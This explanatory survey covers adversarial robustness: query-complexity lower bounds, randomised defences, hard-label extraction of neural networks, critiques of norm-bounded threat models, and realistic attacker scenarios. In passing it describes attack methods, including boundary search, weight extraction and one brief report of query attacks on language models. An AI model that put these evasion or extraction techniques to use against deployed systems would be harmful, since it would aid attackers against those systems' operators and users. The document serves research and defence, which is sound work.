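
### Nearest neighbour, an ellipsoid and a straight line

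A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke test it on points spread evenly over two parallel intervals of length m, a distance z apart, with one class on each. The training set has 2m examples, an average of one per unit of length on each interval. The attacker may move a point by z/10.

The weak spots are gaps between training examples. A point that the attacker pushes straight towards the other interval ends up 0.9z away from it. If the nearest example of the point's own class is further away than that, and an example of the other class lies directly opposite, the classifier gets the point wrong. This can happen in gaps longer than about 1.79z. The gaps fall at random, and knowing where they are in one stretch doesn't help an attacker find them in another, so the attacker has to search the whole length. Głuch and Urbanke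 prove that the number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to m, provided z is not too small.

The attacker's task is harder in the theorem than in the definition. The definition requires half the white-box damage, while the share required in the proof is always above three quarters. An attacker who needs a smaller share might need far fewer queries, because pushing every point straight across already succeeds on some points in long gaps without any queries. Fooling the classifier on one particular input also takes far fewer queries, since the attacker needs to explore only the surroundings of that input, and the number of queries does not grow with m.

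Their other example is the quadratic network on the concentric spheres, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The data look the same from every direction, so the ellipsoid's orientation is random, and this gives the boundary its entropy. Głuch and Urbanke prove their result for a simpler model, in which all the errors lie in one cap that covers 1% of one sphere and is centred on a random direction. The permitted perturbation is about 2.3/√d in d dimensions, or 0.10 in 500 dimensions, which is enough for an attacker who knows the direction to move half of that sphere's points into the cap.

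In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and a plan that works very well for one cap works less well for a cap at nearly a right angle to it. Any single plan is therefore close to optimal for only an exponentially small share of directions, and Theorem 1 gives a lower bound of order d queries. The bound again applies to an attacker who must come close to the full white-box damage. An attack that reaches half of that damage also takes order d queries. In this attack, the attacker sends random points from both spheres, averages the ones the classifier gets wrong, and pushes every input in the direction of that average, which points roughly at the centre of the cap.

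Głuch and Urbanke conjecture, but do not prove, that their result for the cap extends to real quadratic networks. The errors of these networks fill the space between a ball and an ellipsoid, a more complicated region that Głuch and Urbanke expect to be at least as hard to attack. They also derive bounds for errors spread over several caps, but these rest on a further unproved conjecture. They expect an attack with on the order of d² queries to work, because it takes on the order of d² numbers to describe an ellipsoid in d dimensions. For d = 500, d² is 250,000.

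A straight line fitted to the two intervals is far easier to attack, because two points determine it and the attacker can find each by binary search. Finding a point to within a thousandth of the search range takes ten queries, so about 20 queries are enough, however many examples were used to fit the line.

| Classifier | Queries needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbour, two intervals | at least order m | proved, for more than three quarters of white-box damage |
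| one random cap of errors, spheres | at least order d | proved, for nearly all white-box damage |
| quadratic network, spheres | between order d and order d² | conjectured |
| fitted line, two intervals | a constant number | expected |

Query complexity is the number of queries an attacker needs to do half the damage an all-knowing attacker could do, so a classifier with high query complexity can be less safe than one with low query complexity. A support vector machine places the line as far as possible from both classes. With enough examples, it would put the line almost exactly midway between the intervals, and no perturbation of z/10 could then cause an error. Its query complexity would be zero because even an all-knowing attacker could do no damage, but it would be safer than the nearest-neighbour classifier against every attacker.

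The security of nearest neighbour also requires a lot of data, typically on the order of 2^(d log d) examples in d dimensions. If the bound for two intervals carries over to higher dimensions, as Głuch and Urbanke conjecture, an attacker would need a similarly enormous number of queries. But ignoring constants, the number of examples is d^d, which is 10 billion in 10 dimensions and about 10¹³⁴⁹ in 500. Practitioners usually reduce the number of dimensions first, but this also reduces the number of examples needed, and the guarantee depends on that number.

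### Adding randomness on purpose

Developers can also add entropy to a classifier they already have. The defence in Głuch and Urbanke's 2019 paper does this by dividing the input space into random cells and giving each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. If the classes are far enough apart that no cell contains data from both, this at most doubles the error rate, because the new classifier gets a cell wrong only when the original was wrong on at least half of the data in it. Randomised smoothing, a popular defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, has no such guarantee. Głuch and Urbanke construct a task on which it multiplies the error rate by a factor exponential in the number of dimensions.

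In their later paper they restate the guarantee in terms of queries. If the classes are a distance γ apart and the attacker may move an input by ε, the query complexity is at least

constant × γ / (√d · ε).

The two spheres are 0.3 apart. With 500 dimensions and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is about 13 queries for ε = 0.001 but only 1.3 for ε = 0.01. Gilmer and colleagues found errors at an average distance of 0.18 in their trained network, so the guarantee stops applying at perturbations much smaller than that. The defence works on top of any classifier, but doubling the query budget halves the perturbation it can withstand. It also needs either unlabelled data or an extra assumption about the original classifier.

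### A bound that grows with accuracy

Głuch and Urbanke's most general security guarantee, Theorem 4, applies to any learning algorithm that meets three conditions. For at least 99% of training samples, the risk must be at most δ. For at least 99%, the adversarial risk must be at least η. And for every input within ε of the data, the share of training samples that lead the algorithm to get that input wrong must be at most C · δ, where C is a constant. The query complexity is then at least

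log₂(η / (3Cδ)).

The third condition means that the locations of errors must vary from one training sample to the next. Suppose an attacker fixes a plan in advance. Each altered input is an error for at most a share Cδ of the possible classifiers, so on average the plan makes a classifier fail on at most a share Cδ of inputs. By Markov's inequality, a quantity with a small average is rarely large, so the chance that the plan makes a classifier fail on a share η/2 of inputs or more is at most about 2Cδ/η. Theorem 1 converts this small chance into a number of queries. The 3 in the formula allows for training samples that violate one of the first two conditions.

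Take η = 0.5, C = 1 and an error rate of one in a million. Then η/(3Cδ) is about 166,667 and its logarithm is 17.3, so 17 queries are too few for the attacker. Other error rates give these values:

| Error rate δ | Lower bound on queries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 17.3 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 27.3 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 63.9 |

The last row shows the error rate that Gilmer and colleagues estimated for their quadratic network. Halving the error rate adds one query to the guarantee, so a developer would need an error rate of about one in 10³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ to guarantee a million queries in this way.

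### What a guarantee of 17 queries is worth

An attacker could send 17 queries by hand in a few minutes, so the guarantee has no practical value as it stands. But it is a lower bound, and the true number may be far higher. A four-digit PIN, for example, has 10,000 possible values, so by the entropy argument a thief needs at least 14 or so yes-or-no answers to find it. At a cash machine, the thief learns only whether each guess is right, and needs about 5,000 guesses on average. The entropy bound is so much lower because it is calculated as if every answer provided a full bit of information, when "wrong PIN" provides almost none.

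A similar result holds for an accurate classifier if the attacker queries only inputs within ε of the data. With C = 1 and an error rate of one in a million, each such query has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exposing an error. After 10,000 queries, the chance of having found an error is at most 1%. Otherwise, the attacker has received only correct labels, which they already knew, and has to use the same plan as someone who made no queries. To succeed 99% of the time, this attacker needs nearly a million queries. This result follows from the third condition, but it is not one of Głuch and Urbanke's theorems. The guarantee is much lower for unrestricted attackers because they can also query the empty space between the classes, where the label flips and the answers are hard to predict.

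The third condition itself is a more serious weakness. Szegedy and colleagues found that many altered images also fooled networks trained on different pictures, so the locations of errors do not vary freely from one training sample to the next. An attacker who knows the task and the learning algorithm can train their own models and use them to prepare a plan without any queries. If this plan fools newly trained models on 20% of inputs on average, C · δ must be at least 0.2. With η = 0.5, the bound is then below zero, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

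Głuch and Urbanke think an efficient defence would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness if it needed only black-box access to an existing classifier and guaranteed a query complexity exponential in the input dimension d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and 2^d is about 10⁹²⁵. Their own bounds are far lower, except for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs an impossibly large amount of data.

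Theorem 1 alone is unlikely to give an exponential bound for a model of ordinary size. If a model takes B bits to store, there are at most 2^B versions of it, and the best plan against the most likely version works with probability at least 1 in 2^B. The theorem can therefore never guarantee much more than B queries. An exponential bound would need a different proof, one showing that the attacker learns almost nothing from most answers, as with the PIN.

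Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, take a step in this direction by replacing the full bit with the amount of information I that an answer actually reveals. If the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities and the attacker may fail with probability e, the number of queries is at least

((1 − e) · log₂ K − 1) / I.

For a secret of 100 bits and e = 0.1, this comes to 89 queries if each answer reveals one bit and 890 if each reveals a tenth of a bit. The derivation assumes that the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. A simpler formula that they emphasise, log₂(1/e)/I, does not hold in general, because a single reliable answer can reveal a yes-or-no secret with certainty.

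Experiments on seven language models tested the inverse relation between leakage and the number of queries an attack needs. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they could see only the text of the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the word probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier answers, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attacks with a fixed list of queries did not follow this pattern.

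### Attacks that need only polynomially many queries

Research on query-limited attackers predates research on adversarial examples in deep networks. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a small change that gets past a detector such as a spam filter, and they solved the problem for linear classifiers by reconstructing the boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) and its longer successor, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010), extend this work to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The successor gives algorithms that find a nearly minimal change with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the dimension. The earlier paper points out that reconstructing the boundary is hard in general, and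 that these algorithms do without it.

This limits where the entropy argument applies. Głuch and Urbanke hold that a successful attack requires approximate knowledge of the decision boundary. That is plausible for an attacker who must commit to a plan for all inputs at once, but someone who wants to get a single email past a filter needs to know the boundary in only one place. The inside of an ellipsoid is convex, so even the quadratic network belongs to the family that Nelson and colleagues studied.

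Other researchers have gone further and used labels alone to recover whole networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The decision boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find these bends by watching where the label changes, work out which ones belong to the same neuron, and calculate that neuron's weights up to scale and sign. After determining the sign, the attacker repeats the process for the next layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini and others, describes a version that takes polynomially many queries.

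*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many queries this takes in practice for a network with 64 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Recovering the first layer's weights, up to sign, took about 21 million queries, and the second layer took about 1.8 billion. The attack recovered the first layer's 4,160 weights and biases to about 44 binary places, or roughly 183,000 bits in all. It therefore used more than 100 queries per recovered bit, while the entropy argument assumes one.

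*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that some neurons in deep networks are almost always active, and that the number of queries needed to observe one switching off grows exponentially with depth. This growth would help a defender, but the paper also gives a way around it. The attacker infers the missing weights from the next layer, and the reconstructed network behaves like the original as long as those neurons stay on. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), the same researchers recovered complete networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

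Someone who extracts an accurate copy of a network can carry out a white-box attack on the copy, so an attack needs no more queries than extraction does. If extraction takes polynomially many queries, the network cannot have the exponential protection that Głuch and Urbanke hope for. The extraction attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit arbitrary numbers as inputs, and that the model computes with high precision. The networks they extract are also tiny by current standards. However, an attacker doesn't need an exact copy to find adversarial examples, so these query counts probably overstate how many queries an attack needs.

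### Queries by the learner and limits on computing power

Queries can also help the defender. Gourdeau and colleagues study rules that label an n-bit string 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. They show that a learner with only random examples can learn such rules robustly if the attacker may flip about log n bits, but not if that number grows faster than log n. A learner that can query the correct label of any string can identify the rule exactly. No attack then works under their definition, which counts an attack as successful only if the learner's answer is wrong for the altered input. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) studies learners that can query only strings close to the training examples.

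The learner may also be able to query a perfect attacker during training. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm whose number of queries grows with the square of the Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner who sees examples one at a time. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a general lower bound that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dimension. For a dimension of one million, ignoring constants, the lower bound is about four queries and the algorithm's bound is about a trillion.

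Głuch and Urbanke, in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (2021), treat the attacker as a teacher who supplies typical examples of the current model's errors. To reach an error rate of δ, a learner may need a number of random examples proportional to 1/δ, but with such a teacher it needs a number proportional to the ninth power of log(1/δ). The second number grows far more slowly as δ shrinks, but if the constants of proportionality are equal and the logarithm is to base 2, the teacher saves examples only for error rates below about 4 in 10¹⁶.

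Głuch and Urbanke's query bounds all allow the attacker unlimited computing time. Garg and colleagues (2020) limited computing time instead and constructed learning problems on which an attacker with unlimited time succeeds but one restricted to polynomial time does not. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) also considers computing power, and it lets the defender create a string during training that the attacker never sees, similar to the secret in the definition of query complexity. Limits on computing time might make up for the weakness of the entropy bounds, since an attacker may have enough answers to determine a good attack but not enough time to compute it. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) concede that neither their query bounds nor the work of Garg and colleagues shows security for anything but synthetic data.

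## The view that norms permit the wrong changes

Głuch and Urbanke limit what the attacker can learn but keep the norm ball. Other researchers object to the ball itself. It is supposed to contain only changes that preserve the correct label, but it leaves out many such changes and, if ε is large enough, includes others that change what the picture shows.

Researchers use the ball to label altered pictures. Testing a classifier on these pictures requires correct labels, and asking people for each label is slow and expensive. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that researchers instead copy the label of a known picture to everything near it. On Goodfellow's account, it doesn't matter whether a person can see the change. The bound ε should be as large as possible while every picture in the ball still belongs to the original class, because a larger ball lets the test cover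 more inputs. Goodfellow calls this a toy game for basic research, not a model of real security problems.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but is usually a large one in any norm. If a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 3 wide moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black on its left side and 20 turn white on its right. The change measures 40 in l0, 40 in l1, 6.3 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity, the largest value possible. Defences for handwritten digits typically aim at bounds of about 0.3 in l-infinity or 2 in l2, and the shift far exceeds both. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*,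 turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. An l0 bound of 20 would therefore permit that change of digit but forbid the shifted stroke.

Two changes of the same size can also look very different. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce pictures from Wang and Bovik that are all the same l2 distance from a reference picture, yet some look far more altered than others. A larger ε does not solve this problem, because at any given distance some changes are obvious and others are barely noticeable.

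Goodfellow compared the norms on MNIST. For each norm he found the closest pair of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He then measured the distance between a 4 and a copy of it with random noise of up to 0.3 added to every pixel.

| Norm | Closest pair from different classes | A 4 and its noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 63 | 784 |
| l1 | 19.9 | 116 |
| l2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
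| l-infinity | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Under l0, l1 and l2, the noisy 4 is further from the original than some digits are from a different digit. Only l-infinity puts the noisy 4 closer, because it stops the attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation on a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke. Goodfellow prefers it for this reason, but the usable range of bounds is still narrow. A picture halfway between the closest pair of different digits is 0.38 from each, so with a bound of 0.4 the two balls overlap and no classifier can be robust on both digits.

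Gilmer and colleagues also tested a norm-trained defence against large changes that leave the digit intact. They chose the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, which nobody had broken within that bound. They counted every pixel within two steps of a bright pixel (above 0.7) as foreground and let the attacker change all the others freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line at a random angle across the picture. It used no knowledge of the network or its training data, and it needed a median of six queries to find an error.

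The network's developers never claimed it would withstand such changes, so the result does not contradict its measured robustness, but it shows that this robustness did not carry over to other harmless changes. A larger ε would not have solved the problem, because a ball big enough to include the background changes would also contain other digits. The failure counts against the network as well as the norm, since the strokes of every digit were intact.

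### Changes of class inside the ball

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not what the picture shows. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite failure, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. The picture changes class, but the model's answer stays the same. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust to norm-bounded perturbations but fails completely on invariance-based examples.

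A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Almost all pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, so this barely affects accuracy, and the classifier withstands l-infinity perturbations of nearly 0.5. But an attacker can add strokes to a 1 in a grey just below 0.5, so that a person sees a 4. The classifier turns those strokes black, like the background, and still answers 1.

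Jacobsen and colleagues produced the same failure on the two concentric spheres. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it still classifies nearly 100% of test points correctly. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by stretching only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer cannot change. A typical point has to move about 0.7. PGD-style attacks that keep a point on its own sphere find no errors on the inner sphere, so a standard evaluation there would miss the problem.

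### Why no single bound works

Tramèr and colleagues argue that any bound allows one of the two failures. For example, Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change removed the ball and had an l2 size of 23.2, and the other was almost imperceptible and had a size of 24.3. If the bound ε is 23, neither altered picture is within it, so a classifier can pass the robustness test and still fail on the imperceptible change. If ε is 25, both are within it, so a classifier that passes the test must label the picture without the ball "tennis ball".

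In general, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the picture x a different class:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which x + δ shows a different class.

If some harmless change to x is larger than ε*(x), robustness within a bound below ε*(x) does not guarantee that a model will classify x correctly after that change. But if the bound is raised above ε*(x), a robust model must misclassify the picture whose class has changed.

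A better measure of distance would remove the conflict if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly. Anyone with the measure and one labelled picture from each class could classify a new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled picture.

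The argument is weaker for small bounds than for large ones. A bound below ε*(x) leaves harmless changes untested, but it doesn't force the model to fail on them. The claim that training within small bounds does harm therefore rests on experiments.

### Digits that people read differently

For these experiments, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes that alter a digit's class. Their program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match to each digit. It could rotate, shift, shear or resize those images slightly. It then altered the original digit to bring it closer to the match. For l0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to make the new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

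| Permitted change | New label, automated images | New label, hand-made images |
|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated percentages depend on how many evaluators must agree. In their earlier account of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues report that at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 l0 images and 14 of the 100 l-infinity images at 0.3.

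One defence has a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4 can change the classifier's correct answer. On the automated images at 0.4, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the same answer even when the perturbation has changed which digit people see, and in those cases the answer is wrong.

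Undefended networks agreed with people more often than defended ones did. Among the images that people had relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for that bound agreed on none. On the l0 images, the undefended network agreed on 80%, and a defence designed for l0 changes agreed on 38%. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, and the 33% is not stable, because the undefended network also scored 0% at 0.3 in the 2019 version.

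A more systematic test supports the trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD for bounds from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained for larger bounds matched people's labels less often on the relabelled images. Even training for bounds below 0.1 lowered agreement.

Such networks can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains almost nothing that would expose them. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. In a collection this uniform, even the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. That clue survives noise of 0.4, but it would be of little use for handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large bounds still did worse than an undefended one.

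This evidence comes from bounds about ten times the 8/255 that is standard for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only data set on which models withstood such large changes. For photographs, they cite others' findings that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain and that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Some defences aim to withstand changes of 32/255, which are large enough for attackers to blend one class into another. These examples all exceed 8/255, so they don't show that the standard bound is too large.

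### Invalid images at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the standard bound directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why nobody had solved CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and began with the possibility that models were simply too small or had too little data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results:

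loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit gives A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. As the network and the data grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, so on this estimate a model would still misclassify about one image in ten even with unlimited computing power. With the best synthetic images Bartoldson and colleagues had, E rises to about 0.56 and the maximum accuracy falls to about 84%.

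They used the formula to choose an efficient combination of network size and data. The resulting network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with the previous record of 71%, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

The 90% figure is extrapolated far beyond the data. On the fitted line, the record network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, and no network in the study came near a loss of 0.48. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method might have a different ceiling.

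To find out whether the remaining errors were the networks' fault, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and said whether their confidence was high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. They were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, some 25 points less than on the unaltered ones. If they would also have been right on all the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be

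(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer shows the object named by its original label. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, for instance seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. The others no longer showed any clear object.

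Some of the measured weakness comes from the benchmark's rules. The RobustBench leaderboard counts an invalid image as the model's error, even though the original label is no longer right for it. Invalid images make up 28% of the record network's errors. In the other 72%, at least some of the labellers could still recognise the object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, and the gap stays at about 17 points.

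The norm explains even less of the error in weaker models. An ordinary network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0%, so 727 invalid images would account for only about 7% of its errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations made to defeat a robust network fooled people more easily than those made to defeat an ordinary one. Changes that mean nothing to people can fool a weak network, but a robust network is harder to fool without altering what the picture shows. Invalid images therefore become a bigger problem as models improve.

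Three people from the research team are enough to show that invalid images exist at 8/255, but not to determine how common they are. They misread about 11% of the images even before the attack, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. They saw only perturbations designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their score further. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that the 90.46% score does not measure human robustness.

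The share of invalid images could also be an underestimate, because nobody checked the 7,371 images on which the attack failed. The norm balls around some of these images may contain a picture of another class to which the network still gives the old label, and the leaderboard would count that as a success for the network. Tramèr and colleagues found this excessive invariance in digits.

The agreement between the two 90% figures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. One figure is extrapolated from a curve, and the other depends on which images one network happened to fail on and on an assumption about all the rest.

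*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples at 8/255, from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The attacks made Fort's own defence classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the wrong answers. Two examples shown by the defence's developer are not evidence of how common such cases are. Fort's main point was that an earlier attack on this defence had accidentally exceeded the bound by a factor of up to 20, so some class changes blamed on a norm may come from faulty code.

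### The record and a larger human study since then

In April 2026, the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still 73.71%, achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues. Bunzel lists 75.28%, but that is the score of MeanSparse, a modified version of Bartoldson's network, under the standard AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the modification lowers it to 73.10%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04%. The lack of progress since 2024 is what one would expect if gains had become very difficult, but it could also mean that fewer researchers are trying.

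Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a much larger human study, in which 60 participants made 10,080 judgments of 1,008 images. The study does not repeat the count of invalid images, because its images came from an image generator rather than from norm balls around photographs. Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers trained against changes of up to 4/255 and searched for images to which two of them gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Participants then chose between the two labels.

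Each of the four classifiers matched the participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low scores are partly a result of the design. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must pick one, exactly one classifier matches the person's choice, so the average over all the classifiers has to be 50%. The design still allowed one classifier to do better than the others, but none clearly did.

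A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Even after robust training within a norm ball, then, these models' class boundaries differed noticeably from people's, including on pictures that nobody had designed to fool them.

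## The view that real attackers play by other rules

Critics of the norm ball dispute which altered pictures a classifier should get right. Gilmer and colleagues also dispute the usual assumptions about the attacker. They reviewed well over fifty papers that propose defences and found that nearly all used the rules of the standard game. They knew of no work that had used these rules to secure a real system. They accept that small perturbations may be worth studying for other reasons, but think anyone who claims to improve security should name at least one real system whose attackers would have to obey the rules.

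### Five kinds of constraint

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can choose the starting input and by what the input must still do after they change it.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | none found |
| content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
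| non-suspicious input | anything that seems genuine to a person | getting past face recognition while guards watch |
| content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain payload | spam and malware |
| unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past software that looks for copyrighted video. Viewers must be able to enjoy the match, but they don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border, and some pirates just film a television screen.

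In the face-recognition scenario, a group is banned from a building and wants to get any one member inside. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they check that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can send any member in any disguise that passes for a real face. There is no original picture that the disguise must resemble, so it would make no sense to limit how far the disguise can differ from one.

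Spammers and malware authors have even more freedom. A spammer can compose an advertisement from scratch as an image, and some malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of their programs. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. A subtle change can help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't manage one can usually make a visible change or start from another input. They call their scenarios sketches, and their failure to find a case in 2018 does not prove that none exists. Hidden commands to a voice assistant come close to being such a case, since someone in the room might hear them. But the assistant may reveal the attack by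 confirming the command aloud, and a command disguised as background noise need not resemble any particular recording.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on adversarial examples often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction has no reason to keep the change small. This attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any classifier, however robust.

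Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Designers therefore have to make self-driving cars safe when a sign is missing or the classifier overlooks it. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier would be an improvement if it resisted tiny perturbations but misread more unaltered signs.

This argument shows that an easier attack exists, but not that the subtle one is harmless. Human drivers would notice a fallen sign and someone would put it back up, but a sign that only cars misread might stay in place for months.

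The same reasoning applies to other popular examples. A driver could design a number plate that traffic cameras misread, but the misreading may only prompt a person to check the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat the human reviewer too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model reports cancer. Someone able to change the scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record.

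*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who hides one improper request among others chosen to look normal. The attack assumes the attacker has full access to the detection model and knows at least part of the hospital's access log. Thirty percent of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, but a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe only about 140 in a week. The IT staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the model altogether.

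### The test-set attack

An attacker who may try more than one starting input can win the standard game without altering any of them. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The average number of attempts is one divided by the error rate. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.5% accurate on unaltered images, so the attacker needs about 200 attempts. The network with the record robust accuracy of 73.71% is less secure against this attack, because it is only 93.68% accurate on unaltered images and the attacker needs about 16 attempts.

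Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling *Not Hotdog*, a phone app for checking whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who posted them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they did not need to know how the app worked.

The test-set attack is useless to someone who has to get one particular image or program past a filter, but it shows that a defence that helps against one attacker can hurt against another. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered inputs, and they conclude that one should assume such a defence makes a system less secure. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this conclusion because he thinks that how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors matters more than how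 many there are.

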